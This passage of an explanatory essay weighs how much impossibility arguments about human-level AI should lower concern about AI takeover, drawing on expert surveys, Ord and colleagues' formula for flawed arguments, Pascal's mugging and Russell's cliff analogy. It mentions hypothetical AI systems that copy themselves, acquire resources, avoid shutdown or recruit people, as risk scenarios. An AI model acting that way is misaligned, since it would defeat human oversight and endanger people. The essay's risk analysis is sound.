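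Field's data contain one sign that experts who think current methods can produce AGI are also more concerned about AI risk. Only 27% of the experts agreed that existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. The safety researchers were also by far the least convinced that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. But there were only about ten of them, and most came from a single AI safety fellowship, so their answers may just reflect that community's outlook.

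Field emphasises experts' familiarity with concepts such as instrumental convergence, which about 63% had never heard of or knew only by name. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas, and he suggests that explaining them clearly would be a good start. That may help, but concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

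Tech Brew (2025) reports another survey in which researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. This doesn't contradict Gates's finding, because people who expect machines to match humans have more to hope for as well as more to fear. An enthusiast might give catastrophe a 10% chance and expect large benefits otherwise.

Changes over time are also inconclusive. Between 2023 and 2024, the AI Impacts respondents' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved five years closer, and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment doubled. But between 2016 and 2023, researchers' median date moved 14 years closer, from 2061 to 2047, while their median risk estimate stayed at 5%. The 2016 question asked about an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, and the 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment,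 but the comparison gives no sign that concern rises steadily as AGI comes to seem nearer.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views to find out why they disagreed. The worried group, made up of experts, gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, gave 0.12%. The two groups tried to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

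Neither group moved far towards the other. Answering even one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. They agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. People who thought machines could never become powerful enough to do great harm would be unlikely to give such high figures. The participants, a small group the institute had chosen because they disagreed, seem to have differed much more over how soon AI could cause a catastrophe, and how extreme it would be, than over whether it ever could.

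## How much an impossibility argument should lower concern

A person who finds an impossibility argument convincing, but not beyond doubt, should not put the risk of an AI takeover at zero. If the argument is right, no human-level machine can ever take control. But as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains, an argument that a disaster can't happen gives the probability of the disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound, so the person also has to allow for the chance that it isn't.

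### The formula for flawed arguments

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

The overall probability of catastrophe is a weighted average of the probability if the argument is sound and the probability if it is unsound, where the weights are the chances that the argument is sound and that it is unsound.

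Ord and colleagues imagine a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and gives the catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The reader's overall estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

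Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone is 95% confident that human-level AI is impossible, but thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI takeover this century if the argument for impossibility is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. This is a twentieth of what the risk would be without the argument, but most people would still take it seriously, as they would a 1 in 400 chance of their flight crashing.

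Doubt about an argument can only raise a risk estimate of zero, though it could just as easily lower an estimate of 50% as raise it.

### How much confidence an argument can earn

To bring the risk in this example below one in a million, the chance that the argument is wrong has to be below 0.000001/0.05, which is 1 in 50,000. The person would need to be more than 99.998% confident. If a takeover would be less likely in the first place, less confidence is enough:

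| Confidence that human-level AI is impossible | Remaining risk if a takeover otherwise has a 5% chance | Remaining risk if it otherwise has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 99.998% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50 million |

A single published paper can rarely justify 99.998% confidence. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that biomedical journals had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Mathematicians and physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers, but journals also leave many flawed papers unretracted.

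Checking the calculations is not enough, because an argument can also fail in its theory or in its model of the case. In the 19th century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one kind of lithium. The fault Guerzhoy found in the Ingenia theorem is also in its model of the case.

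Several independent arguments can justify much more confidence than one. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis with three layers. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If it also lost its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million.

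Ord and colleagues still thought the analysis should not settle the question, given what was at stake. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote it, spoke of a probability below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, because the chance of an unnoticed mistake is far larger.

Someone could similarly combine Penrose's argument, the Ingenia theorem and the argument from complex systems, since they have different premises, but this helps little when each faces a serious objection. If each had an independent 80% chance of being wrong, there would be a 51% chance that all three were wrong.

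Extreme confidence can also come from a law that has survived a vast number of tests, which is why physicists can dismiss a perpetual-motion machine without looking inside it. Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to such a machine, but as Rapaport objected, no established law of physics rules it out. The University at Buffalo says practically everyone in the field accepts the mathematical limits on what computers can compute that Landgrebe and Smith rely on, but a person can accept those limits and still think human-level AI is possible.

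### Where the 5% comes from

Under the formula, the risk isn't zero, but its size depends on the 5%, which needs its own support. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so human-level AI might be impossible even if every existing argument for this fails. The 5% therefore has to combine the chance that people will build human-level AI with the chance that it will take over if they do. For example, someone might put these at 50% this century and 10%, assuming the impossibility argument fails.

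It would be wrong to take the 5% directly from a survey, although it happens to match the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The researchers surveyed had presumably already allowed for the possibility that nobody would build human-level AI, so multiplying their answer by the chance that the impossibility argument fails would count some of that doubt twice.

The zero in the example also leaves out the dangers of AI below human level. If such systems have a 1% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, the total risk is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.2%, and most of it comes from systems that the impossibility argument doesn't cover.

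Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may also be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take an impossibility argument at face value, the 10% chance that they are right still leaves a risk of 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, in the example.

### Pascal's mugging

Ord and colleagues argue that a small chance of an enormous disaster can deserve attention without every far-fetched fear deserving it too. Nobody can prove with complete certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way it could. Keeping hold of the pencil therefore seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out.

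A harder case is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In Bostrom's version (*Pascal's mugging*, 2009), a mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word, the expected reward is 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal hesitates, the mugger can promise more.

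*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that this objection has little to do with AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". It adds that rough expert judgements are often all anyone has. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to rely on either. This is a good reply if the risk is anything like 1 in 400. It is weaker against someone with good reason to be 99.998% confident, who could fairly complain that the case for concern rested entirely on the size of the disaster.

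*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version closer to the debate about AI. A mugger in a pub asks for a free pint, citing the tiny but realistic chance that everyday actions will affect humanity's whole future. The example is awkward for people who worry about extinction because a disaster can be fairly likely while any one person's chance of preventing it is minute. Suppose a donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. If the future would otherwise contain 10^16 people, the donation saves 10,000 lives in expectation.

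In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. The advice is sensible because an argument that a donation would do astronomical good can be as flawed as an argument that a machine is impossible. But someone who distrusts such estimates can still support a government programme that has a realistic chance of cutting a 1 in 400 risk by a tenth.

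### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Worrying about a small risk takes time and money that people could spend elsewhere. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that researchers can't study every problem at once. They argue that making extinction a priority takes effort away from work on surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers, while work on those harms doesn't make extinction harder to prevent. For example, a rule against publishing powerful models makes sense if the danger is an AI that escapes human control, but it may also make AI less transparent and help large companies keep a monopoly. Richards and colleagues support some research on existential risk but object to ranking the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

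They give asteroids as a precedent, since an impact is so unlikely that people spend relatively little on preventing one. But Ord and colleagues, who cite an estimate of one in a billion per year for a large impact, note that governments still pay for studies of the danger. A 0.25% risk over a century is about 1 in 40,000 per year, which is 25,000 times higher. The AI figure is invented, so the exact ratio means little. Still, anyone who wants astronomers to track asteroids and accepts an AI figure even roughly that high has a reason to want some work on the risk of AI takeover.

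*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

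Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. This example is less convincing now that California has a law on frontier AI, though the state didn't have to repeal its deepfake laws to pass it.

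The paper concedes some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. That is a reason to check its evidence with some care.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test, which consisted of three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. Participants remained highly concerned about AI's present problems even after reading dramatic warnings about the future. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present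 ones.

This is good evidence that one worry doesn't simply push out another in people's minds. But Richards and colleagues focus mainly on laws, research budgets and experts' time, and a person can worry about two things more easily than a parliament can debate two bills at once. Settling that part of the argument would take evidence about how institutions spend their time and money.

### The driver and the cliff

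In a *New York Times* opinion piece, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) objects to people who carry on as usual because they believe superintelligent machines will never arrive. He compares them to a bus driver who speeds towards a cliff with all of humanity on board and says, "trust me, we'll run out of gas before we get there!"

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell calls this "betting against human ingenuity". In another article, he gives an example of such a bet going badly. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is memorable because Rutherford was wrong, and people seldom retell the stories of scientists who correctly said that something would never work, such as those who turned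 away inventors of perpetual-motion machines.

The best answer to Russell is that a driver heading for a cliff can reasonably rely on running out of fuel if he has read the gauge. He is in no danger if he has fuel for 5 kilometres and the cliff is 500 kilometres away. Landgrebe and Smith would say they have read the gauge and the mathematics leaves no doubt about the result. Russell's comparison therefore doesn't refute them, but it does show that the reading must be very accurate when everyone is on the bus, and that a driver who is only 95% sure of it should at least find out whether the brakes work.

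A critic can also deny that human-level AI would lead to catastrophe. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, replied to Russell, who had imagined a superintelligent climate system that decides to restore the atmosphere by getting rid of people. She thinks a machine with general intelligence would develop its goals through life in human society and would be restrained by common sense and values, which she considers essential to general intelligence. She admits she can't prove this. If she is right, the danger is much smaller, but her argument could also be flawed, so the formula applies to it too.

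Mitchell adds that speculation about superintelligence can't be a basis for policy until people understand intelligence better. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules for machines that nobody can describe, but a less convincing reason to do nothing, because people's poor understanding of intelligence is also a reason to doubt that the machines will be safe.

The comparison also understates the downsides of caution. Braking would delay bus passengers by a few minutes, while slowing AI could delay new medicines. But Russell's preferred solution is closer to fixing the steering than to braking. He wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, and therefore ask permission and let people switch them off. If that worked without unreasonable drawbacks, it would be worth doing even if AI never reached human level.

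### Preparing now or waiting for a sign

People who think the danger is remote could agree in advance on a warning sign and act only when it appears. Waiting would save effort if the sign never came. It could also make precautions more useful, because those designed for an unknown technology are often the wrong ones. For example, airport safety rules written in 1900 would probably have been designed for balloons.

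Like Yampolskiy, Russell argues that preparations may take a long time, and he adds that nobody knows how long. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work on it. Waiting is riskier with human-level AI, because nobody can calculate a date for it as astronomers could for the asteroid. Russell thought in 2019 that making his approach work could take a decade. If it does, a sign that came three years before the danger would be seven years too late.

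In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* recommended that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent harms, and said there was "plenty of time" to deal with superintelligence. Its main reason was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. A year later, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering for two AI research projects without human help, though their scientific judgement was poor. The sign that Brookings said was missing had at least partly appeared, judged by the standard of a technician. Someone who accepted Brookings' reason for waiting should now be less willing to wait, although this doesn't prove that a takeover is near.

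Richards and colleagues suggest other signs, which they call red flags. These include an economy so automated that AI no longer needs people to mine its metals or build its power stations, and governments giving AI control over weapons of mass destruction. Both would be alarming, but a machine that could persuade or pay people to do its work might become dangerous before the economy was fully automated.

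People also have to recognise a sign and agree to act on it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that new abilities sometimes surprise a model's own developers, and that no leading AI company joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for. A sign is more useful if people decide in advance who will look for it, how they will measure it and what will happen when it appears. Companies that set capability thresholds in their policies are trying to do this.

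People who think human-level AI is impossible have little to lose by naming a development that would count against their view, because they expect it never to happen. A human-level machine would refute Landgrebe and Smith, but by then it would be too late to start preparing. They could instead name a lesser achievement that their argument rules out, such as a system that stays reliable for years in a changing workplace without retraining. Such a system would give them a reason to lower their confidence while there might still be time to prepare.
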